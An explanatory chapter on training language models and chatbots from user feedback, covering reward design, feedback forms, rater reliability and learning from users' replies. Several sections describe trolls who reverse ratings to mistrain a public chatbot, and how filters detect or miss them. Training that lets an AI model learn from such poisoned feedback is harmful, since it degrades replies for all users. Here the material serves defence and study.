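The answer to a factual question is easier to check than a translation, which can be good in many ways. In extractive question answering, the system answers by picking a phrase, or span, from a given paragraph. Gao, Choi and Artzi (2022), in *Simulating Bandit Learning from User Feedback for Extractive Question Answering*, simulated users who compared each span the system chose with the known answer. An exact match earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned −0.1. Other reward values made no significant difference.

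Gao and colleagues measured results with the F1 score, which gives partial credit for words shared with the right answer and has a maximum of 100. On SQuAD, a standard collection of questions, a system initially trained on only 64 written examples improved from 18.0 to 81.6. On NewsQA, a system with the same number of examples fell to 1.1, and they suspect the cause was errors in the answers they used to simulate users. They also flipped some rewards at random. Where learning worked without noise, flipping 8% of the rewards did little harm. Flipping 20% made learning fail on SQuAD when the system had started from 64 examples. A system can therefore tolerate more careless users if it is already fairly good before it starts learning from them.

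Gao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Continually Improving Extractive QA via Human Feedback*, repeated the exercise with paid workers. The workers chose a topic and asked a question they did not know the answer to. The system either highlighted an answer in a Wikipedia paragraph or replied that the paragraph did not contain one. The worker then marked the response as correct, partially correct or wrong.

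The system makes up to two decisions, whether to answer and which span to choose, and each gets its own reward.

| Decision | Correct | Partially correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply that there is no answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Decide to answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose this span | 1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

If the user marks a span as wrong, the paragraph may contain a better one or no answer at all. The developers can't tell whether the system was right to answer, so the decision to answer gets 0 and only the span gets a small penalty. If the system wrongly replies that there is no answer, the mistake is clear, and the penalty is 1. Gao and colleagues made the penalty this large because their early models gave this reply too often. A version without this division of credit, which treated "no answer" as another span, gave that reply for only 65% of the questions that had no answer, compared with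 80% for the full system. It also gave that reply more often when there was an answer.

The main study had nine rounds with 1,831 interactions and cost $3,330, including the collection of test questions. The F1 score rose from 39.2 to 66.6, and the share of replies that users marked as correct rose from 47.7% to 69.4%. When Gao and colleagues brought the first model back in the last round, users marked 47.9% of its replies as correct, so the gain did not come from users asking easier questions.

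The system improved mostly by learning when not to answer. The first model said "no answer" to 5.5% of questions, although 35–40% of the test questions had none. On those questions, its score rose from 12.5 to 64.0 after one round and to 74.1 after nine. On questions with an answer, its score rose only from 55.4 to 62.0 over the nine rounds. Yes-or-no feedback on whether to answer may therefore have taught the system more than the finer judgments about spans. Gao and colleagues did not test a version without the "partially correct" option, so that option's contribution is unknown.

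Smaller, repeated rounds worked better than a single large one. The F1 score was 56.6 after 800 reactions to the first model, but 64.3 after four rounds of about 200 reactions, with each round using the latest model. In a sample of 100 reactions from the first round, 18% were wrong.

### What "partially correct" is worth

Users label the answers, and the developers assign each label a number that can change which answers the system learns to give. One worker asked where the name St Albans comes from. According to the paragraph, the town is named after "the first British saint, Alban". The system answered "Alban", and the worker marked this as partially correct.

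Suppose the system can answer questions like this with either the bare name or a longer phrase. Users always call the bare name partially correct. They call the longer phrase correct 60% of the time and wrong 40% of the time, because it sometimes includes the wrong words. With the rewards in the table, the longer phrase earns an average of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.56. The bare name earns 0.5, so training favours the longer phrase. Training would favour the bare name if the reward for "partially correct" were 0.6. It would also favour the bare name if that reward stayed at 0.5 but the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 0.1 to 1, because the longer phrase would then average only 0.2. Raising either the partial reward or the penalty therefore pushes the system towards the safer answer.

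This calculation assumes that the system tries both answers, but the system in the study always shows its most probable answer. If that is "Alban", a reward of 0.5 makes "Alban" even more probable, and the system may never try the longer phrase for that question. Only a negative reward would make other answers more probable.

Subtracting a baseline would make the value of the label "partially correct" change over time. The average reward for spans was 0.48 in the first round and 0.74 in the last. With these averages as baselines, the label would count as +0.02 at first and −0.24 at the end. It would turn from faint praise into criticism as the system improved, much like the feedback of the dog trainers in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiment. Gao and colleagues' update has no baseline, so a partially correct answer counts as a success throughout.

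### Pointing to the part that failed

A grade shows how bad a reply was but not what to change. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) collected several kinds of feedback on the same conversations. Their chatbots write a search query, look through the results and write a reply. Paid workers asked the chatbots for help with tasks such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas.

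After each reply, the worker said whether it was satisfactory. If it was not, they described the problem in their own words and chose whether the bot needed a better search query, better use of the results or some other improvement. They then wrote a better query, marked the relevant passage or wrote a better reply. The conversation continued from the corrected version so a weak bot did not get stuck.

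Each kind of feedback needs its own training method. The bot learns to imitate corrected replies. Corrections to a component train it to write the better query or find the right passage. When users give free-text feedback, it learns to predict their comments, in the hope that this also helps it write better replies. The most successful method for yes-or-no labels was DIRECTOR, which adds a second output to the language model. This output estimates whether each possible next word belongs in a satisfactory reply, and the bot combines the estimate with the word's usual probability.

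The table gives the percentage of replies that workers considered good in new conversations, for two bots of similar size.

| Feedback used | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2 | 49.3 |
| Free text | 37.0 | 51.3 |
| Yes or no, with DIRECTOR | 37.8 | 55.5 |
| Corrected replies | 40.3 | 52.2 |
| Corrections to components | 42.0 | 56.7 |
| Yes or no and corrections to components | 47.0 | 59.1 |

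Corrections to components were the best single type of feedback for both bots, but the other results depended on the bot. SeeKeR learned more from yes-or-no labels than from corrected replies, likely in part because there were more labels. In the first set of training conversations, all 38,523 replies had a yes-or-no label, but only 6,601 had a correction. The training method also mattered. With an older method, in which the bot wrote several replies and a second model picked the most promising one, SeeKeR scored 53.7% with the same labels instead of 55.5%.

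Corrections to a component are useful only if developers can train that component. SeeKeR selects a passage in a separate step before it replies. After training, workers blamed its search queries for 8.6% of replies, down from 11.9%, and its use of the results for 10.5%, down from 12.5%. BlenderBot 2 has no such step. Its search queries improved too, but the share of replies blamed on its use of the results rose from 18.6% to 20.8%.

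The workers also supplied the correction, so the experiment does not show how much it helps just to know which component failed. Specific questions may also get more reliable answers. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) found that raters agreed more about particular aspects of an answer than about which of two answers was better, because the aspects were defined more concretely.

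### How much to ask

The workers in these chatbot conversations were paid to answer every question. Xu and colleagues warn that requests for detail might discourage ordinary users. Gao and colleagues say nobody knows how often real users would respond or how carefully they would check an answer.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how response rates and noise affect the choice between a button and a form. Suppose that out of 1,000 users, 100 would press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 20 would fill in a form that asks which of eight equally common faults occurred. A thumb rating that is wrong one time in ten provides 0.53 bits, so the 100 ratings provide 53 bits. A form without errors provides 3 bits, so the 20 forms provide 60. If people pick the wrong fault one time in five, each form provides only about 1.7 bits, and the total drops to 34. Bits don't measure everything. The name of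 a fault may be exactly what an engineer needs, but the 20 people who fill in forms may be unusual, and the thumb ratings cover five times as many situations.

Developers can avoid this choice by asking for a thumbs up or down first and making further feedback optional. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) recommends this approach. In collaboration with eBay, the researchers inspected 40 products with generative AI features and found that 32 collected feedback, most often with thumbs. They then designed a tool in which the thumbs open a form with a list of possible problems and a text box, both optional, and tested it with 13 eBay users.

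The users mostly preferred thumbs to five stars, which one said had "too many shades of gray". Most thought eight was a reasonable number of problems to list, and many also liked having the text box. Most thought an option to attach a screenshot could be useful, but many of them said they probably wouldn't use it. Interviews with thirteen people about imagined problems can't establish how many users would fill in the form in daily use.

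More categories do not always produce more information. Product specialists at eBay found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate" in existing forms. In the tests, people who chose "Stereotyping or bias" also chose "Offensive or inappropriate", so Frik and colleagues recommend combining the overlapping categories. They also advise against making the list compulsory, because a user's problem may not be on it.

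Even a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can be ambiguous. Some users thought it rated the text or image they had just received, and others thought it rated the whole feature. Users disagreed even more when a reply combined text with product recommendations. A developer who assigns the rating to the text may therefore be training on a judgment of the products, as eBay may have done with its stars. Frik and colleagues suggest a label such as "Share feedback on image" and separate thumbs for each part of a complex reply, but the specialists thought that separate thumbs could also confuse users and would take them more time.

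Some kinds of work already produce detailed corrections. *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study of AI agents that learn from feedback without changes to the underlying model, gives as examples a resolved support ticket, an expert review and a policy ruling. In each case, somebody works out the right answer for their own reasons, and developers can use it for training without asking the user anything.

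## A public chatbot whose users include people who mislead it

Kojima and colleagues admitted people to their game only after a tutorial and a quiz, and they suggested giving less weight to feedback from unreliable followers. A system on the open web learns from anyone who uses it. Some people press buttons without looking, some can't judge what they see, and some enjoy teaching the system the wrong thing. Follower quality, meaning how reliably a partner's reactions reflect the quality of the output, therefore varies a lot. Developers often have to estimate it from the same reactions the system learns from.

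### Cobot's 254 trainers

*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes an early example, a program called Cobot that took part in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people met in virtual rooms to chat. Every few minutes, Cobot chose one of nine actions, such as proposing a topic, introducing two people, starting a word game or staying silent. Anyone present could reward or punish it with a command. Gestures that people already used with each other, such as a hug or a spank, also counted, but for less. Cobot attributed all feedback to the latest of these nine actions. It also answered people who spoke to it, so a reward for a good answer sometimes went to an unrelated action.

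From May to October 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of these users, 218 gave 20 or fewer and 15 gave 50 or more. One person, User M, gave 594, almost a fifth of the total.

The researchers measured people's consistency indirectly, by looking at how far each user's feedback had moved Cobot away from choosing at random. Most users hardly moved it, because they gave too little feedback or showed no clear preference. User M was the extreme exception, and Cobot learned to choose roll calls for M with a probability of 0.99.

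Some feedback that looks inconsistent has a reason. User O seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had already been several, so O would look erratic in a log that left out the earlier ones. Feedback also declined over time, even from users whose tastes Cobot had learned well, because satisfied people saw no need to keep rewarding it. This lowered the average reward, which Isbell and colleagues concluded was a poor measure of Cobot's progress.

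They had expected a few people to supply most of the feedback, so they trained a separate policy for each user and combined the policies of whoever was in the room. M's love of roll calls therefore affected Cobot only when M was there. A chatbot with a single policy for everyone does not limit a user's influence in this way.

### What each kind of partner does to the reward

Suppose a good reply deserves +1 and a bad one −1. The table shows the average reward that different invented users would give each kind of reply. The last column, which shows the difference between the two averages, matters most because training depends on that difference.

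| User | Good reply | Bad reply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive and honest | +1 | −1 | 2 |
| Careless, slips one time in five | +0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Careless, always presses thumbs-up | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Unskilled, misses the same half of all mistakes | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Inconsistent, rates on a whim half the time | +0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Hostile, reverses four ratings in five | −0.6 | +0.6 | −1.2 |

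Random slips in rating slow learning but don't change its direction. The unskilled user does more harm than the zero in the table suggests, because that zero is an average of −1 for the mistakes this person notices and +1 for those they miss, such as a false date in a fluent answer. Training on these ratings teaches the model to make the mistakes that people miss.

Inconsistency is common even among paid raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had rated in PRISM, a collection of scores from 1 to 100. The median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart to more than half of their pairs. Across all pairs the share was only 20%, so the result depends on whether one counts people or pairs. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions, probably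 because it contained nothing to have an opinion about.

Feedback from hostile users can cancel out feedback from honest ones. If half the users are like the first in the table and half are like the last, the difference falls from 2 to 0.4. If more than five in eight were hostile, training would make bad replies more likely. Far fewer hostile users can matter when they choose their targets, and studies have found that a few users can shift a model through their ratings.

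### Honest ratings in hostile conversations

In August 2022, Meta put a chatbot with 175 billion parameters on a public web page. In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the system and their plan to keep training it on what its users said and did. Users could rate any message with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a thumbs-down they could choose a reason.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. Only 19% contained a rating. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and about a quarter of the conversations met that threshold. Two flagged messages are enough in a conversation of average length, and the researchers call the split rather arbitrary.

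They then had three crowdworkers judge samples of the chatbot's messages. The table gives the percentage that a majority of the three considered good.

| User's rating | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 91.7 | 80.9 |
| None | 84.8 | 76.6 |
| Thumbs-down, "nonsensical" | 54.4 | 48.2 |
| Thumbs-down, "inappropriate" | 44.0 | 50.0 |
| Thumbs-down, "off topic" | 38.8 | 35.6 |

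People who were rude to the chatbot still rated it fairly honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages that users liked but only 36% of those that users called off topic. How someone writes is therefore weak evidence of how they rate, and a developer who threw out all feedback from abusive conversations would lose many useful ratings.

A thumbs-up provides little information, since most of the chatbot's messages were good. A thumbs-down is more informative but less reliable. Crowdworkers considered 49% of all disliked messages good, with each reason for disliking a message weighted by how often users gave it. Not all of these dislikes were mistakes, since a user who asked a question may know better than a crowdworker whether the reply answered it.

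### Checking single ratings and whole users

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, asked how a learner can find the honest users, or helpers, and ignore the trolls. They built a test called SafetyMix, in which a model learns from users' labels whether a message is safe or unsafe. The messages and correct labels came from earlier work with crowdworkers. The researchers divided the messages among imaginary users, half helpers and half trolls, with about ten messages each, and changed the trolls' labels. Each training set had only 200 messages. They tested the model on a separate set of 1,000 correctly labelled messages and gave safe and unsafe messages equal weight, so guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

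To check single ratings, the researchers split the data into several parts and predicted the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others. They removed every example where the prediction disagreed with the user's label. To check users, they counted each person's disagreements and removed everything from anyone above a threshold. A combined method removed the worst users first, then the suspicious examples from everyone else.

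The table shows error rates in percent. The perfect filter removes exactly the mislabelled examples, which is possible only because the researchers planted them and so knew which they were.

| Trolls in the data | No filter | Single ratings | Whole users | Both | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Reverse four labels in five | 31 | 19 | 23 | 12 | 8 |
| The same, on difficult messages | 29 | 18 | 23 | 11 | 5 |
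| Call everything safe | 21 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Call everything unsafe | 22 | 21 | 21 | 10 | 5 |
| Label mostly at random | 16 | 8 | 13 | 8 | 6 |
| Send only difficult unsafe messages and call them safe | 21 | 31 | 38 | 28 | 5 |

A user's history helps identify trolls because they mislead the chatbot repeatedly. If the classifier is right 75% of the time, it disagrees with 25% of a helper's labels and 65% of the labels from a troll who reverses four in five. A single disagreement is weak evidence, since helpers produce so many. But over ten labels, the classifier disagrees at least five times with 90% of such trolls and 8% of helpers.

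In Ju and colleagues' results, the method that worked combined removing whole users with checking single ratings. This supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that methods based on users work best. Against every kind of troll, removing whole users alone did no better than checking single ratings, and it usually did worse. A troll who reverses four labels in five still gets one right, so removing that troll also discards good data, which hurts when there are only 200 examples. Even with the combined method, only 54% of the examples removed against the ordinary trolls were troll examples, and the rest were good.

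They also tried a gentler method that gives every example a score:

$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\, f(x) + (1-\alpha)\, g(\text{the user's other examples})$$

Here $f$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the user's label, $g$ is the average of $f$ over the same person's other examples, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The method removes examples that score below a threshold. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a doubtful label with $f = 0.4$ scores 0.65 if the person's other labels average 0.9, and 0.3 if they average 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the method keeps the label in the first case and removes it in the second. This method reached an error of 15% with ordinary trolls and was the only user-based one that did no measurable damage when everyone was honest.

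Every filter in the table except the perfect one made things worse when trolls sent only difficult unsafe messages and labelled them safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier had no correctly labelled examples of such messages to learn from. This kind of filter can detect a false label only when enough other users have labelled similar messages correctly.

They also tested the scoring method on 527 messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations, where a person's other messages helped to identify the bad ones. That test covered what people wrote, not how they rated. The evidence on ratings comes from the later study, in which Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on 94,428 real reactions. The model agreed with crowdworkers 80.7% of the time. When the researchers first removed users whose reactions too often contradicted a model's predictions, agreement rose to 82.0%. Training on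 22,928 judgments by crowdworkers instead gave 88.8%. The comparison favours training on crowdworkers' judgments, because the test used crowdworkers' unanimous verdicts, but filtering clearly helped much less than it had in SafetyMix. Trolls do not make up half of real users, and much of the disagreement between users and crowdworkers has causes other than trolling.

Xu and colleagues got better results from the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings by using them indirectly. Training a smaller version of the chatbot directly on the ratings brought no significant gain. When they instead trained a reward model on the ratings and used it to label all the chatbot's messages, the share of replies scored as good rose from 83.3% to 89.5%, as judged by another reward model rather than by people. A likely reason is that the reward model pools many users' ratings, so one person's odd ratings have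 less influence.

### How much a rating should count

Removing a user is an all-or-nothing decision, but *Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) gives a formula for partial trust. Its agent learns a game from the score and from a teacher who labels its actions right or wrong. The teacher knows the right answer, but each label is correct only with probability $C$, the consistency of the feedback.

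Suppose an action has received $a$ approvals and $b$ disapprovals. If the action is right, the probability of these labels is proportional to $C^a(1-C)^b$. If it is wrong, it is proportional to $(1-C)^a C^b$. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is right. The common factors cancel, and only the difference $D = a - b$ remains:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^D}{C^D + (1-C)^D}$$

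With three more approvals than disapprovals, the probability is 0.98 if $C$ is 0.8 but only 0.65 if $C$ is 0.55. At 0.55 it takes 20 more approvals than disapprovals to reach 0.98. Taking logarithms of the odds shows why:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = D \, \log\frac{C}{1-C}$$

Each label adds or subtracts a fixed weight, $\log\frac{C}{1-C}$. This is 1.39 for $C = 0.8$ and 0.20 for $C = 0.55$, so one label from the better teacher is worth about seven from the other. The weight is zero at $C = 0.5$ and negative below that, so approval from a known troll counts as evidence against the action. The same reasoning works with a separate $C$ for each person. For example, one approval from someone with a $C$ of 0.9 outweighs three disapprovals from people with a $C$ of 0.6, and leaves the action with a 73% chance of being right.

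Griffith and colleagues tested this in small versions of the games Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. Even at a consistency of 0.55, feedback on every action helped the agent learn faster than it did from the score alone. But labels accumulate in a small game because the same situations recur, while a chatbot's reply usually gets at most one rating. With one rating, $D$ is 1 or −1, and the probability is $C$ or $1-C$. The discount then amounts to multiplying the reward by $2C-1$, so a thumbs-up counts as 0.6 when consistency is 0.8 and as 0.1 when it is 0.55.

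With $C = 0.8$, the formula also gives 0.98 for both 103 approvals with 100 disapprovals and three approvals with no disapprovals. But a teacher with that consistency would approve of a right action about 162 times in 203, so a nearly even split suggests that $C$ is wrong or that people want different things.

### Estimating reliability without knowing the answers

Griffith and colleagues gave the agent a value for $C$ and left the problem of estimating it to later work. When the true value was 0.8 and the agent assumed 0.55, it hardly benefited from the feedback. Assuming 1.0 happened to speed up learning in these games, but the researchers warn that overestimating $C$ can lead to a bad policy when feedback is rare.

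Developers can estimate a person's $C$ by testing them on outputs of known quality. Someone who judges 16 of 20 correctly has an estimated $C$ of 0.8, with a standard error of 0.09. But most of Cobot's users gave no more than 20 rewards and punishments in five months, so a test of that length would have used up all the feedback they were willing to give.

Showing people the same output twice checks their consistency without needing known answers. If each rating is independently correct with probability $C$, two ratings agree with probability $C^2 + (1-C)^2$, which is 0.68 for $C = 0.8$. However, the result is the same for $C = 0.2$, and a troll who reverses every label is perfectly consistent, as is someone who always makes the same mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks also miss people who understand the question differently, such as those who take "helpful"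 to mean "emotionally supportive".

Comparing several people reveals more. Suppose Ann and Ben agree on 74% of replies, Ann and Cleo on 58%, and Ben and Cleo on 56%. If their errors are independent, each pair satisfies

$$2 \cdot \text{agreement} - 1 = (2C_1 - 1)(2C_2 - 1)$$

The three equations give a $C$ of 0.9 for Ann, 0.8 for Ben and 0.6 for Cleo, although nobody has said which replies were good. Values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would fit equally well, so choosing between the two sets requires assuming that most people are honest.

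*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies the same idea to larger groups. The method iteratively estimates the true preferences and each annotator's reliability together, then weights the more reliable judgments more heavily in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes models with a similar parameter for each annotator's reliability or expertise. These methods need several people to judge the same output, but a live chatbot's reply usually has only one reader, so a model's prediction has to replace the other judgments, as it did in SafetyMix.

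A single $C$ can also be misleading. Crowdworkers considered about 83% of BlenderBot 3's messages good, so a user who pressed thumbs-up on everything would agree with them about 83% of the time and seem very reliable. Estimating each person's approval rates for good and bad replies separately avoids this problem. For this user both rates are 100%, so their approval is no evidence that a reply is good.

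### People who merely disagree

Estimates based on agreement can penalise people for having unusual opinions. In an invented example, 80% of users like short replies, 20% like detailed ones, and everyone rates honestly. The two groups disagree on half of the replies and agree on the rest. Users in the minority therefore match the majority 50% of the time, which gives them a $C$ of 0.5 and a weight of zero. The system then ignores both their taste and their reports of plainly broken replies.

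Similarly, if a safety classifier mislabels a dialect or slang as abuse, a filter that rates users by their messages will discount feedback from everyone who writes that way.

*Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem on two datasets in which earlier researchers had identified the spammers. In one, 123 people judged whether language was harmful. In the other, 207 workers answered questions about their jobs. The study ranked people by reliability using three common methods, then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked. At best, removing people helped only for the lowest 2–4%. Beyond that, the filters increasingly removed honest people with minority views, and the average answer moved away from the honest group's average.

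The filters failed partly because they targeted the wrong behaviour. Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. When "No" is a common answer, someone who always gives it agrees with others more than an honest person with unusual views does.

Removing inconsistent people can also change what the model learns. In a second dataset, in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave ratings about 13 points lower. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The researchers did not test whether leaving them out would produce a better model. Age, politics and other traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by choosing raters from particular groups.

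Some methods try to separate error from disagreement. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) estimates a separate correct answer for each group of people and measures each person's reliability against their own group. In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for a standard method that assumes one correct answer for all. *NUTMEG* requires knowing who belongs to which group, which the operator of a public chatbot often doesn't know. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) instead forms groups from people who tend to agree. But trolls who rate alike would also form a group, and the method would treat their ratings as a point of view.

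## Reading feedback from the user's next message

Only 19% of conversations with BlenderBot 3 contained a rating, but any conversation that continues contains a reply. Implicit feedback can also come from what people do, such as whether a programmer keeps a suggested line of code. An advantage of replies is that users can say which part was wrong. Suppose a person asks an agent to pick out the man among ten figures, two of which look like men, and it picks the wrong one of the two. Pressing a "bad" button would rule out that figure and leave nine possibilities, while replying "No, the other one" would identify the right figure.

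Adults give children feedback in their replies. *Repair in Children's Language Acquisition* distinguishes three ways of asking a speaker to repair what they said. "Huh?" shows only that something went wrong, much like a thumbs-down. "You saw what?" shows where the problem is, and "You saw a bird?" also offers the missing word.

A child says "I falled" and the adult asks "You fell?" *Conversational Repair and the Acquisition of Language* (Clark, 2020) examines how such exchanges guide children's learning. *Adult reformulations of child errors as negative evidence* (Chouinard and Clark, 2003) explains why a reformulation like this identifies the error so well. Both sentences have the same intended meaning, so the difference between them must be the correction. Apart from the switch from "I" to "you", only the verb has changed. After a bare "no", the child could not tell whether the adult objected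 to the verb or didn't believe the story. The 2003 study covered only five children, aged two to four, so it provides little evidence of how much children in general depend on reformulations.

Users of an AI system rarely give it a corrected version of its answer to compare with the original. When users rephrase a request, they revise their own words rather than the system's. The change suggests what the system misunderstood but not what it should have written, and the new request may also ask for something extra. The reply therefore has to be interpreted before the system can learn from it, and recent methods use a language model to do this.

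### Turning replies into labels

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had a model interpret the replies it received in a game called MultiRef. As in Gul and Artzi's reference game, two players see the same ten tangrams in different orders. Here a person can take several turns to get the model to select three to five of them. The model selects or deselects figures after each message but can't write back. The pair wins once the model has selected exactly the target figures, and loses if it hasn't done so after 20 turns. Since there are 582 possible sets of targets, people tend to describe a figure or two at a time and comment on what the model does.

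The player was IDEFICS2, a model with eight billion parameters that handles text and images. Chen and colleagues first trained it on 25 games between people. After each round of games with live users, their method, ReSpect, reviews every action. It shows the original IDEFICS2 the text of the conversation up to the user's next message and asks whether that message was positive or negative feedback. One version also allows "neutral".

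In an invented game, the person writes "the man with the hat" and the model selects figure F. The person replies "no, the other one", so the selection of F gets a negative label. The model then deselects F and selects C, and the person writes "now the bird". Moving on counts as approval, so the switch from F to C gets a positive label.

The model does not see the figures while it assigns labels. Chen and colleagues reason that people express approval and frustration in similar ways whatever the task, so a model can recognise these reactions even when it is bad at the task. Workers checked a sample and found that over 90% of the actions labelled positive had received a positive or neutral reaction. The last action in each game gets no label because no message follows it.

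Chen and colleagues combined the two sets of labels with three training methods, which made six versions:

- Imitation trains only on actions with positive labels.
- REINFORCE gives rewards of 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative, and applies the inverse propensity weight to failures, as Kojima and colleagues did.
- KTO, a method for learning from separate good and bad examples instead of comparisons, uses the positive and negative labels and drops the neutral ones.

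Each version played about 330 games per round with paid workers. All six ran for three rounds, and the best one, imitation with two labels, continued for another three. Its win rate rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game shortened from 8.9 turns to 6.7. When Chen and colleagues brought the first model back in the last round, it won 33% of its games, so the workers' experience explains almost none of the gain. The study cost $11,180 for 55,004 messages, or about 20 cents each.

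The model improved less on individual turns. It did exactly what a human listener would have done in 53% of turns, up from 31%. Pairs of people won every game. The model could win four games in five at this accuracy because its partners kept correcting it.

Labelling more cautiously made performance worse. With three labels, the model marked more of the truly positive replies as neutral, which made the training data slightly cleaner but smaller. Negative labels did not help either, although leaving out criticism had hurt performance most in Suhr and Artzi's comparison of their agents. The number of alternatives may explain the difference. An agent in CerealBar chooses among a few movements, so making one less likely leaves a good chance that the next choice is right. In MultiRef, ruling out one selection still leaves hundreds of others. KTO also had problems, and one version began to produce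 nonsensical commands such as "Deselect select".

So the most successful version discarded the label it got from "no, the other one". It learned from the corrected selection that followed, but only as a response to the whole conversation, including the correction. This teaches the model what "the other one" means, but doesn't directly teach it to choose C when it first hears "the man with the hat". Relabelling could create an example that does, by pairing the first description with the figure the user finally accepted. Chen and colleagues suggest that later work could recover more than a single number from each reply, such as an explanation in words.

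### Turning replies into hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the content of a user's correction as well as its tone. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, an AI agent that works on a person's own computer, while the agent is in use. A separate judge model extracts two signals from each reply the user sends.

For one signal, the judge evaluates the agent's response and the user's reply several times, giving a score of +1, −1 or 0 each time, and the majority score becomes the reward. Wang and colleagues call this reward binary, although it has three possible values. Every word of the response gets the same credit.

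The other signal is a hint. If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply (there is none in "thanks, looks good"), it condenses the correction into a short hint and adds it to the original prompt. The agent's own model then estimates, at each position in its original response, how probable each word would have been given the hint. Training moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards these estimates. Unlike Thinking Machines' experiment, this method doesn't need a stronger model, because the same model provides the target probabilities when given the hint.

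For a word $v$ at a given position, let $p(v)$ be its probability without the hint and $p_h(v)$ its probability with it. The training signal is

$$A_v = w_v \cdot \mathrm{clip}\left(\log \frac{p_h(v)}{p(v)},\; -C,\; C\right)$$

The weight $w_v$ is the word's probability divided by the total probability of the model's four most likely words at that position. Clipping keeps the logarithm between $-C$ and $C$ so that no single word dominates the update. $C$ was 1 in the experiments with OpenClaw.

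Wang and colleagues give "you should have checked the file first" as an example of a reply. Suppose the agent answered a question about a project with "The deadline is Friday", without opening the project file. The vote is −1, and the hint is "Read the project file before answering". The probabilities in this table are invented, and those of the four most likely words at each position are assumed to add up to 1.

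| Word | Probability without the hint | With the hint | Reward from the vote | Signal from the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.60 | 0.10 | −1 | −0.60 |
| deadline | 0.90 | 0.88 | −1 | −0.02 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | −1 | 0.00 |
| Friday | 0.50 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.11 |

With the hint, the first word gets most of the negative signal, because that is where the agent started to answer instead of opening the file. Once the sentence has begun with "The", "deadline" is still a sensible way to continue. The hint also raises the probability of "Let", as in "Let me check the file", from 0.10 to 0.70 at the first position, where "Let" gets a signal of +0.10. The vote makes the whole sentence less likely but does not favour any particular replacement.

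A bad hint can push the model in a useless direction, so the system generates several and keeps the one that least changes the model's most likely words. In a test with a larger model, the agent took an average of 12.5 sessions to learn what its users wanted when it used both votes and hints chosen this way. It took 15.8 sessions with votes alone and 16.1 with votes and randomly chosen hints.

A language model simulated all the users in these tests. It played a student who wanted homework answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. The opening message of a session never mentioned these preferences. Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first response to satisfy the preference three times in a row. The table gives the averages for the smaller model they used in the main experiment.

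| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Vote and hint | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Vote only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hint only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, which stores notes and leaves the model unchanged | 14.5 | 15.1 |

Hints contain more information than votes, but learning from hints alone was much slower because many replies contain no correction. Combining the two worked best, although when each user had a separate model, the combination was hardly better than stored notes. The preferences were also easy to check, since grading counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens and comments counted as friendly if they included phrases such as "well done!" The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn simple style preferences from replies, but it doesn't show that replies can correct the agent's factual mistakes.

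### Finding the turn that a reply refers to

An agent may take several steps in response to one message, such as looking up a booking, comparing flights and asking a question. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, treat everything between two user messages as one segment and assign it credit based on the user's next reaction. They call this method Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA).

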